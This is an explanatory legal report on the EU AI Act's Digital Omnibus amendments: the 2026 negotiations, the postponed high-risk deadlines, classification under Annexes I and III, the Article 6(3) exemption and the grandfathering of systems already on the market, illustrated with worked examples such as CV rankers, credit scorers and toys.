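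The best practical argument against the exemption was that moving a large group of products out of the Act could have delayed those standards further, when their delay was the main reason for the postponement. Casovan reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the CEN-CENELEC work on AI standards, hoped for no structural changes to the high-risk rules because they would undo some of the groundwork of the past few years. On the other side, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the extra negotiating time as a chance to avoid "up to 31 billion euros" in unnecessary compliance costs. Its statement did not explain the figure or the period it covered.

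The ban on sexual deepfakes was a smaller obstacle. Both sides wanted one, but Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports that they also disagreed on its details.

The talks failed even though the negotiators had agreed on the dates, because the question of products was still open and trilogues follow the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

### Why they did not pass the dates separately

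Parliament and Council could in principle have passed a short law with only the new dates and argued about products later. They had done something similar in 2025 for the EU's rules on companies' sustainability reporting, when they adopted a "stop-the-clock" directive less than two months after the Commission proposed it and left the content of the rules for later.

The Commission presented the AI amendments separately from its changes to data protection and other digital laws. Addleshaw Goddard's *AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that the EU fast-tracked the AI part because of the August deadline. But the AI proposal still combined the urgent changes to the dates with many others that could have waited.

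On 5 March, *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that political groups in Parliament were considering dividing the proposal further by splitting the vote into two stages. The obstacle then was the powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The same day, Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that the groups' negotiators backed a delay. The committees nevertheless voted on a single text less than two weeks later, and Parliament and Council kept the proposal together after the April talks failed.

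The most likely reason for keeping everything in one law is bargaining power. The deadline was the EPP's best means of getting concessions from the Council on products. If the dates had been settled first, governments that liked the existing structure could have delayed the rest of the proposal. Members who mainly wanted the ban on sexual deepfakes had a similar reason to keep the proposal together. As a result, companies with Annex III systems had to wait for the outcome of a dispute about products in which they had no stake.

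### The compromise of 7 May

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after another night of talks. They moved the machinery law, one of the 12, to Section B. The other 11, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts, stayed in Section A. For these 11, the deal allows the Commission to switch off individual AI Act requirements where the product law already offers the same protection.

For example, if the EU's medical device rules required a risk management process equivalent to the one in Article 9 of the AI Act, the Commission could limit Article 9 for those devices. The manufacturer would then run one process under one law. The new Article 2(13) permits this only for the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to these products.

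The Council of the EU wrote in its press release of 29 June that the Commission would do this through "implementing acts", but the Official Journal text provides for delegated acts. Parliament or Council can each block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Parliament has no veto over implementing acts, which a committee of national representatives reviews. Under the Official Journal text, Parliament could therefore block a Commission act declaring a weaker product law equivalent.

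The Council gave up less of what it had demanded in April than Parliament did. The EPP and Germany won an exemption for machinery, an important German industry, but not for the other products. This disappointed industry groups. In *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Bracy quotes DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that medical device makers would still face overlapping duties. CCIA Europe called the postponement of the high-risk rules the "bare minimum".

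BEUC, the consumer organisation, objected from the other side that future delegated acts could undermine existing safeguards. The conditions in Article 2(13) and the veto reduce that risk, but the Commission will have to judge what counts as equivalent protection, which could revive much of the April dispute.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

After the deal, Parliament and the Council still had to turn the agreed text into law. Taylor Wessing (2026) cites a 13 May letter forwarding the text to Parliament. By custom, the Council uses such a letter to promise that it will accept the text if Parliament adopts it unchanged, so that no second round of votes is needed. Lawyers and linguists also had to check the wording, since a regulation is equally binding in all the EU's official languages.

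Parliament approved the text on 16 June but was much less united than in March. Abstentions rose from 23 to 174, while votes in favour fell by 146 and votes against rose by only 12. Parliament's press release lists the totals, but not who abstained or why. Members who wanted a broad exemption for industry and those who wanted none both had reason to be unhappy with the deal, and they could show it by abstaining without endangering the new dates or the ban on sexual deepfakes.

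The abstentions did not put the law at risk, because at this stage it needed only a simple majority of votes cast, which exclude abstentions. Of the votes cast, 88% were in favour, compared with 93% in March.

The remaining steps were formalities, but each took time. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, asked the ambassadors to put the law on the Council's agenda as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate. The ministers approved it on 29 June, the day before Cyprus handed the Council's rotating presidency to Ireland. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

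EU laws that set no other date enter into force on the twentieth day after publication. Article 4 of the Digital Omnibus shortened this to the third day because, as Parliament and Council explain in recital 46, the general application of the AI Act was about to start. The law was published on Friday 24 July and so entered into force on Monday 27 July. Under the usual rule, it would have entered into force on 13 August, 11 days after the 2 August deadline.

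Under the three-day rule, the Official Journal could have published the law as late as 30 July for it to enter into force on 2 August. The law met that deadline with six days to spare. The steps after the deal took 81 days, including 40 between the deal and Parliament's vote. At the same pace, a deal reached after 13 May would have come too late, so a second failed trilogue in May would have forced Parliament and Council either to rush the remaining steps or to miss the deadline.

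## Systems due by 2 December 2027: the uses listed in Annex III

To find out whether the 2 December 2027 date applies to a system, its provider compares the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. If the purpose matches a listed use, the system is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it. This rule applies whatever technology the system uses and however large the company is, even if a person makes the final decision.

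### The eight areas

The deadline of 2 December 2027 applies to all eight areas in Annex III, because Article 113 refers to the annex as a whole. Press summaries of the postponement often leave out two of them: essential services, which include credit scoring, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A bank that relied on such a summary could wrongly conclude that it had no deadline in December 2027.

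The table gives one listed and one unlisted use for each area. Several examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and most of the others follow from the Act and its preamble.

| Area | Listed in Annex III | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Searching camera footage for faces stored in a database | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport |
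| Critical infrastructure | A safety component that controls pressure in a gas network | Software that only lowers a power station's fuel costs |
| Education | Scoring exams | Drawing up timetables |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Answering employees' questions about holiday rules |
| Essential services | Assessing whether a person can repay a loan | Assessing a company from its balance sheet |
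| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | An accounting firm's search for money laundering under its own legal duties |
| Migration and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Checking whether a passport is genuine |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge interpret the law in a case | Removing names from judgments before publication |

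Annex III expressly excludes identity verification, financial fraud detection, travel document checks and tools that only help to organise political campaigns. Most other uses fall outside it because no entry matches them. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses through delegated acts.

A small change can turn an unlisted use into a listed one. If the border gate in the table also compared the traveller's face with a police database, it would be a remote biometric identification system and therefore high-risk. The accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it carries out the money laundering checks required by law. If the police hired it to evaluate evidence in an investigation, it would act on their behalf, and the law enforcement entries would cover its software.

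For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components, so the Digital Omnibus's narrower definition of that term affects these systems as well as regulated products. But software meant only to improve a power station's efficiency still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

Listing a use in Annex III does not make it legal. Police who want to search camera footage for faces still need a basis in EU or national law, and some of these searches are banned outright.

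### The Commission's late guidelines

The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under Article 6(5) must include practical examples. They were due by 2 February 2026, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, 12 days after the deal on the new dates. Under the old calendar, companies would have had less than 11 weeks to comply after seeing the draft.

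According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation deadline for the draft from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The final text may treat some of the examples differently. Parts of the draft will also need updating because the Commission wrote it before the Digital Omnibus became law. For instance, it still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for systems already on the market.

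Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them. A company can disagree with the Commission's reading, but it should record its reasons before an authority asks for them.

### Who decides what a system is for

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore chooses the purpose, but must describe it consistently. A firm that calls its program a "writing assistant" in the contract but shows it ranking job applicants in a sales presentation has given it a purpose listed in Annex III. The provider must classify the system before placing it on the market.

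General-purpose products, such as chatbots, are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

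On this reading, a chatbot sold without clear limits could be high-risk for its provider from December 2027, even if most customers only use it to write emails. This is open to challenge, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. Treating a provider's silence as intention blurs the two. The Commission's concern is still reasonable, because a provider could otherwise profit from high-risk uses while leaving the legal duties to its customers. Many providers will probably exclude high-risk uses in all their materials, leaving customers who ignore the exclusions to bear the consequences.

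Under Article 25(1), a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. It then has to produce the technical documentation, test the system and meet all the other provider duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Article 25 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so for Annex III systems this rule also applies from 2 December 2027.

The company that originally sold the system is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and how the system fails, and access for testing. It also makes refusing to help punishable by a fine. If the original provider clearly ruled out such a change, it does not have to help, and the customer has a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil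 them.

It is less clear how much a customer must do to have "modified" the purpose. Setting up a chatbot with standing instructions to score every employee would surely count, but asking it a single question about one employee might only be misuse. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to settle this.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) exempts systems that match a listed use but do not materially influence the decision. A provider can claim the exemption if its system meets at least one of four conditions.

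The system may perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's example is software that sorts applications to schools and universities by the level applied for. If the software also ranked the applicants or marked documents as "less useful", the task would no longer be narrow.

The system may improve work a person has already completed, for example by pointing out contradictions in an official's finished report. Software that proposes a substantially different decision does not meet this condition.

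It may detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The teacher must have finished grading first, and the software must not change or replace the grades without proper human review.

Finally, it may do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim could qualify, but one that recommends whether to grant the claim could not.

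The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. To stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts, it counts components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a listed purpose.

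A listed system cannot use the exemption if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Using people's records to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be.

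This rule allows few exemptions in employment, education and lending, where most listed systems are meant to evaluate people. It also makes the condition on past decisions hard to use. In the draft, the Commission describes software that looks for deviations in a company's hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. The Commission considers this profiling, so the exemption does not apply. But a tool that finds anomalies in one teacher's grades also reveals something about that teacher. To stay exempt, its provider would have to limit it to checking the grades and make sure the school does not use it to appraise staff.

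A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before placing the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. According to the draft, the assessment should describe the intended purpose and explain why the system matches a listed use, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. Both duties come from Article 6(4), so they also begin on 2 December 2027.

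The European Parliament and Council kept a simplified registration, in which providers no longer have to submit a summary of their reasons or a list of the member states where the system is on sale, but still have to name the condition they rely on. In recital 22, they call registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but a member of the public, such as a rejected job applicant, who looks up the system will see that its provider claimed an exemption but not its reasons.

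Nobody has to approve the exemption in advance. Under Article 80, an authority can check it later and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules, it can also impose a fine.

### Four systems and their dates

The answers below apply to systems that first reach the EU market on or after 2 December 2027, because a separate rule covers systems on sale before that date.

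**A tool that ranks CVs** falls under the employment area of Annex III, which lists the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. Even if a recruiter always makes the final choice, the tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*), and a ranking does. The provider cannot claim the exemption, because the tool evaluates applicants from their personal data and therefore profiles them. The high-risk rules apply to the tool from 2 December 2027.

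A program that only converts CVs into a standard format and removes duplicates could be exempt if it is sold separately. The Act's preamble gives both functions as examples of narrow procedural tasks. The provider would still have to document and register the program. If it is part of the ranking tool, however, the Commission would assess the two together and treat the whole as high-risk.

A bank uses one AI system to estimate whether people will repay a loan and another to spot forged payslips. The credit scorer matches the Annex III entry on creditworthiness and profiles applicants, so the high-risk rules apply to it from 2 December 2027. Annex III explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud detector has no high-risk deadline and its provider does not need to document or register an exemption.

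The bank has to keep the two purposes separate. If it feeds the fraud detector's output into the credit score as a general measure of reliability, it is using that output to judge creditworthiness, and the Commission would probably treat the two systems as one. A fraud alert that only stops a forged application should remain outside the high-risk category. The alert does affect whether the applicant gets a loan, but if that were enough to make the detector high-risk, the exclusion in Annex III would have almost no effect.

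Loans to small businesses are a disputed case. In the draft, the European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, whose credit scores Annex III covers. It also says that Annex III does not cover scoring the owner of an unincorporated business if the system uses only business data. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a sole trader is personally liable for the business's debts. Until the Commission explains the difference, a cautious bank would plan for December 2027.

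The bank must also assess the credit scorer's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

**Exam monitoring software.** A university buys a program that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags possible cheating. Annex III lists the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests, so the program is high-risk even though a member of staff reviews each flag. The exemption is very unlikely to apply, because the program evaluates students' behaviour and its flags influence whether the university accuses them of cheating. The rules apply from 2 December 2027.

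Checking that the person at the keyboard is the enrolled student is identity verification, which is not listed in Annex III. If the program infers from students' faces or typing that they are nervous, it is recognising emotions, which the Act has banned in education since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. The postponement does not affect that ban, so the university cannot wait until 2027 to switch the feature off.

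**A general chatbot used to rate staff.** A manager gives a chatbot notes on each member of a team and asks it to score their performance. Annex III lists the evaluation of workers' performance and behaviour, and scoring people this way is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. The relevant date for this use is 2 December 2027, but who has to comply depends on how the chatbot's provider presented it.

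If the provider advertised the chatbot for staff appraisals, the provider's duties fall on that company, and the manager's employer is the deployer. On the Commission's reading, the same is true if the provider sold the chatbot for general use without clear limits. If the provider consistently ruled out such uses and the employer made them part of its appraisal process anyway, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25. It would then need technical documentation for a system it did not build, and the company that built the system would have no duty to supply it. Before December 2027, the employer should stop the practice or buy a system whose provider accepts responsibility for that use. It also needs to find out whether its managers already use the chatbot for appraisals, because a purchasing department that bought it for writing emails may not know.

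## Systems due by 2 August 2028: AI in regulated products

Annex I of the AI Act lists product safety laws, not products. A lift maker therefore has to read Article 6(1) of the Act together with the EU's lift law to find out whether the date of 2 August 2028 applies.

### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

To be high-risk under Article 6(1), an AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside assessment.

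In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right if its provider sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose and an Annex I law regulates it directly. Any other AI in a regulated product must be a safety component to be high-risk under these rules. AI can be high-risk however it is delivered, including as a software update or a remote service. Consumer goods are not exempt, but the Commission expects most AI in fridges, washing machines and televisions not to be high-risk, because a fault would usually cause only inconvenience.

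### When a product "requires" an outside assessment

EU product laws mostly draw on a common set of assessment procedures, known as modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer alone checks the product. Nearly all the others involve a notified body in the design, the production or both. If a law lets the manufacturer of a simple, low-risk product use module A freely, AI in that product is not high-risk.

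The toy rules are less clear-cut because they allow module A only if the maker has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. In the draft, the Commission says that the maker may choose the procedure, but that the choice does not change the classification. It therefore rejects the argument that the law does not "require" an outside assessment because a toy maker can avoid one by following the standards. The same position appears in the preamble to the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation. The Digital Omnibus implies it too, because the amended Article 43(3) lets makers of high-risk products keep the option of relying on standards, which would be pointless if having that option meant a product was not high-risk.

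A product can therefore meet the assessment condition even if its manufacturer doesn't hire a notified body. In recital 20, the European Parliament and Council explain that the condition in Article 6(1) depends on what the product law requires for that type of product, and does not restrict the manufacturer's choice of procedure. If the product law allows a procedure based on standards, the manufacturer can still use it after adding high-risk AI to the product.

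But under Article 43(3), the maker may use that route only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286, the only AI standard cited in the Official Journal so far, mainly covers Article 17. If the standards for Articles 8 to 15 are still missing in August 2028 and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, a maker of toys with high-risk AI will need a notified body even if the toys meet every toy standard. These companies would then lose a cheaper procedure as well as the presumption of conformity.

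Under Article 6(1c), also added by the Digital Omnibus, an outside assessment does not count if the product law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. This matters most for the radio equipment law, which covers almost everything with a wireless connection. According to the draft, that law already lets makers assess safety themselves without following any standard. The radio equipment law alone is therefore likely to make few wireless products high-risk.

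### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component can qualify as a safety component because of either its purpose or what happens if it fails.

In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and Council rewrote the purpose test so that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Recital 7 adds that the provider determines this purpose, and it excludes systems that serve solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Being built into a regulated product does not by itself give a component a safety function. A new Article 6(1a) puts these exclusions into the binding text.

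The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a page for companies, gives examples of AI that passes the purpose test. One system shuts down equipment when it detects a dangerous gas concentration. Another predicts when worn safety-related parts need replacing.

Under the new Article 6(1b), an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, even if its provider built it for something else. Without this failure test, the purpose test would be easy to avoid, because providers write the descriptions of their own products.

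The draft guidelines illustrate this with a household gas appliance. An AI system adjusts the combustion to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance is designed so that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the AI is a safety component. Software that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because its failure would lead only to cold rooms or higher bills.

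The failure test therefore depends more on how a product is engineered than on how it is marketed. The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of performance as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological harm qualifies, but financial loss and inconvenience do not. If a boiler has an independent sensor that cuts off the gas whatever the AI does, its maker has a good argument that the AI endangers nobody, but would need to prove it with an analysis of how the system can fail.

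The draft still quotes the old definition, but its description of a safety function is close to the wording that Parliament and Council adopted. They left the failure test in Article 3(14) unchanged, so most of the examples should still apply.

The new provisions are not fully consistent. Article 3(14) also covers failures that endanger property, whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI system's only function is to make a boiler more efficient, and the worst it could do is flood an empty cellar. The system matches the definition in Article 3(14), but Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. An authority could argue that a function capable of flooding a cellar is not "non-safety related", so the exclusion does not apply. The final guidelines would be a good place to settle this.

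### Section A and Section B

If a system meets both conditions, its maker's duties depend on which part of Annex I lists the product law. The dispute over this division nearly caused the Digital Omnibus to fail.

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices, diagnostic tests, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, radio equipment, protective equipment, pleasure boats, cableways, equipment for explosive atmospheres | Cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, marine equipment, aircraft, civil aviation security, and now machinery |
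| Source of the AI requirements | Chapter III of the AI Act | The sector's own law, once the EU has added them |
| When makers must comply | 2 August 2028 | When the sector's rules say so; for machinery, 2 August 2028 at the latest |

Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost all of the Act. The provisions that still apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which amend other laws and contain final provisions. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only once the sector's law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

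The European Parliament's timeline gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in Annex I products generally. For vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft, the AI Act instead requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for them. The Act sets no deadline for those rules, and recital 27 says only that they will come "in due course". A carmaker will therefore not have to prepare the Act's technical documentation for lane assistance in August 2028, even though the Commission considers it a safety component because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

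The Digital Omnibus closed a gap in this arrangement for aviation. The Commission's duty to consider the AI requirements now covers seven more articles of the civil aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The existing aviation authorities stay in charge, and the existing certification procedures still apply.

### How the machinery rule works

Machinery is the one sector in Section B with a deadline. Parliament and Council moved it there on 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus deleted the machinery law from Section A and added Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the new Machinery Regulation, to Section B. Since then, the AI Act's high-risk chapter has had no future application date for machine makers.

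In its place, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements for machines. (This is a different Annex III from the AI Act's list of uses.) The new requirements must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They could legally apply earlier, but this is unlikely because the rule that determines which AI in machines is high-risk does not apply before that day.

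Until machinery has its own AI standards, if a maker follows the AI Act's harmonised standards, its machine will be presumed to meet the new requirements. The maker also deals with a single law. According to Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, the maker will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

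Some protection may be lost in the transfer. The Commission has to write the AI requirements as "health and safety requirements", but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A rule that a safety camera must recognise people of every skin colour fits easily, since a missed person could be injured, but a rule against discrimination that poses no physical danger is harder to fit. The list of articles to be reflected also leaves out Article 26, so this route will not impose the deployer's duties on factories that use the machines.

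**If the delegated acts are late**, no specific high-risk AI requirements would bind robot makers, though their robots would still have to meet the ordinary machinery safety rules. The AI Act's own requirements would not apply in the meantime, because Article 2(2) excludes Section B products from them regardless. The rule on borrowed standards would not help either, because following those standards only shows compliance with requirements that would not yet exist.

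Parliament and Council wanted to avoid this "legal gap" (recital 42), but a deadline does not guarantee that the Commission will act on time. EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. Sweden took the Commission to court and won in 2015, but the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

Parliament or the Council can object to a machinery act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the end of March 2028. If it waited that long, robot makers could get the final text only a few days before their first duty under it applies.

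### Where product law can replace parts of the Act

Article 2(13), the compromise on overlapping duties from the May negotiations, may give makers of Section A products some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify in delegated acts which systems qualify, which duties it limits, to what extent and under what conditions.

The Council of the European Union's June press release mistakenly refers to "implementing acts". The agreed text that the Council circulated in May already provided for delegated acts, so the mistake was not left over from an earlier version of the deal. An early legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, also refers to implementing acts, so the error may still appear in companies' planning documents.

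For medical devices, risk management is the most obvious requirement for the Commission to limit. Limiting the Article 10 duty to examine training data for biases would be harder to justify, unless the device rules contain a comparable duty. The Commission has no power to limit Article 26, so a hospital would still have to monitor the system.

A maker probably cannot decide for itself that two rules are equivalent before the Commission acts, because Article 2(13) leaves the scope of each limitation to the delegated acts. So if the Commission misses this deadline, the full duties will apply in August 2028. That delay would burden the companies, whereas a delay in the machinery acts would leave workers with less protection.

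Even if the Commission adopts the act on its deadline of 2 August 2027, the act may not take effect until the period for objections ends in November, or in February 2028 if Parliament or the Council extends it. An extension would leave makers six months to adjust before August 2028. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on fitting the AI Act's risk and quality management into a company's existing systems. The AI Act already allows this, so a maker can plan for one set of files before it knows which duties will be removed.

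MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association, had favoured Parliament's plan to put all AI requirements into the sector's own rules. It now looks to a separate revision of the medical device laws, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. According to Osborne Clarke, the revision would move both medical device laws from Section A to Section B. Taylor Wessing (2026) says the aim is to make the device rules the primary framework. If Parliament and Council adopt that part of the proposal, device makers will find their AI duties and dates in their own sector's law, as robot makers now do.

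### Four products and their dates

These answers assume that the product first reaches the EU market on or after 2 August 2028.

**A diagnostic image reader** marks possible tumours on X-rays for a radiologist. Under the EU's medical device law, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs assessment by a notified body. The program is itself the regulated product, so it can be high-risk without being a safety component. The exclusion for user assistance concerns only safety components, so it does not apply even if the maker calls the program "assistance" for radiologists. The program is high-risk under Section A, and the AI Act's requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The medical device assessment covers these requirements, so the maker does not need a separate procedure.

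A lift company uses AI to time the closing of the doors and detect obstacles. The company's aim is to shorten waiting times, which is not a safety function, but the doors could injure a passenger if the AI failed. The Commission uses this example to illustrate the failure test. The lift law also requires a notified body, so the controller is high-risk, and the same date of 2 August 2028 applies. If a separate mechanism reliably stopped the doors whenever they touched someone, the company could argue that the AI's failure endangers nobody. Software that only decides where an empty lift waits would normally fall outside the category.

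**A talking toy** is the hardest of the four. The Commission says that AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component, and the same should be true of AI that chooses between a doll's recorded sentences. But a doll with an open-ended chatbot could tell a child to try something dangerous or cause serious psychological harm. If that is a realistic result of a malfunction, the chatbot meets the failure test. On the Commission's reading, the toy also meets the assessment condition, even if its maker follows the standards and never uses a notified body. The maker of such a doll should plan for 2 August 2028 unless it can show that its safeguards make serious harm very unlikely. Connecting to the internet by radio does not make the doll high-risk.

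A factory camera system that detects people near a robot and stops the arm before it can hit them has a safety function, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. A system that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits that description, but it is less clear whether a system whose training ended before sale does. If the camera system requires this assessment, it is high-risk under Article 6(1), but its maker has to follow the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation, which are due by 2 August 2028. An AI program that plans the arm's movements to save electricity could also be high-risk if a fault might make the arm hit a worker.

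### Systems that fall under both annexes

Some systems meet the conditions of Article 6(1) and also match a use in Annex III of the AI Act. One example is software that decides how urgently emergency department patients need treatment. Annex III lists emergency triage of patients, and the software will usually be a medical device that a notified body must assess.

Read literally, Article 113(c) makes the earlier date apply to the triage software. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2) and Annex III", and the software is such a system. The provision setting the later date for Annex I systems contains no exception exempting the software from duties that have already begun.

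Some arguments support the later date. Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk "in addition to" those in Article 6(1), which could mean that the two groups are separate. Parliament and Council also wanted to give product makers more time. However, the amended Article 43(3) expressly covers systems that belong to both groups. For Section A products, it requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product law. The triage software would therefore go through the medical device procedure, but this provision does not address the date.

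The section on application dates in the European Commission's draft guidelines gives 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other, but no rule for systems in both. A provider of triage software should plan for 2 December 2027. It could face the full set of duties for a while before any relief under Article 2(13), because an extended objection period could run until February 2028.

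The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to Annex III, so a medical device that qualified for it would still be high-risk under Article 6(1) from 2 August 2028. Triage software that profiles patients by evaluating their health could not use the exemption at all.

For machinery, the literal reading could end some protections for workers after eight months. Suppose the camera system that stops the robot also scores how fast each worker moves. Annex III lists the evaluation of workers' performance, so duties would begin on 2 December 2027. But from 2 August 2028 the system would also be high-risk under Article 6(1), and under Article 2(2) "only" a handful of articles would then apply to it. The duties that protect workers from unfair scoring would lapse because the same system also stops the robot. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this odd result, for instance by treating the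 scoring as a separate system. The maker should also treat it as separate and prepare it for December 2027.

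## Systems already on the market before the new dates

A CV-sorting program that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk rules. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before its application date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which include providers, deployers and importers. A supermarket chain that bought the program in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it. On a literal reading, a rejected applicant could not demand an explanation from the chain under Article 86 either. The Act's bans still apply to exempt systems, as do data protection and discrimination law.

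### How the cut-off moved

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council changed that date from 2 August 2026 to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". A system launched in March 2027 is therefore exempt. If they had changed only Article 113, it would have had to comply from 2 December 2027. Any further postponement of Chapter III would automatically move the cut-off again.

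| Systems | Original cut-off | Cut-off now | Deadline for systems on the market before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | As above for each kind | 2 August 2030 |
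| Parts of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

For Annex I systems, the cut-off moved by 24 months and the application date by 12. The original cut-off was the same for both groups, even though the rules for Annex I systems were due to apply a year later. A company that launched an X-ray reader in October 2026 would therefore have had to make it comply by August 2027. Under the new dates, the reader is exempt, and so is any competing product launched before August 2028.

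The new wording is imprecise, because different parts of Chapter III have different application dates. Recital 39 refers to systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, so the sensible reading is that the cut-off for each group of systems is that group's new date. Software that falls under both annexes, such as emergency triage software, could have either cut-off, so its provider should assume the earlier one.

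The exemption may not help robot makers, because it frees them only from the AI Act and their AI requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission adds a similar exemption there, a robot model first sold in 2027 may have to meet the new requirements when its maker sells more units after August 2028.

### One sale before the date

According to recital 39, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" lawfully reached the market. If a firm sells one copy of its CV-sorting program on 30 November 2027, it can sell 5,000 identical copies in 2029 without any new duties or certification. If it makes the first sale on 3 December 2027 instead, all 5,001 copies have to comply.

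This is unusual in EU product law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, applies "placing on the market" to each individual item. Under that approach, every copy sold in 2029 would have had to meet the rules in force that year. The approach works better for physical products such as lifts than for software, because the customers of an online service may all be using the same running copy.

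The rule about types and models appears only in the recital, which is not binding, so a rejected applicant could argue that Article 111(2) exempts only the particular copies already sold. The firm would probably still win, because the article can be read either way and EU courts often use recitals to choose between possible meanings.

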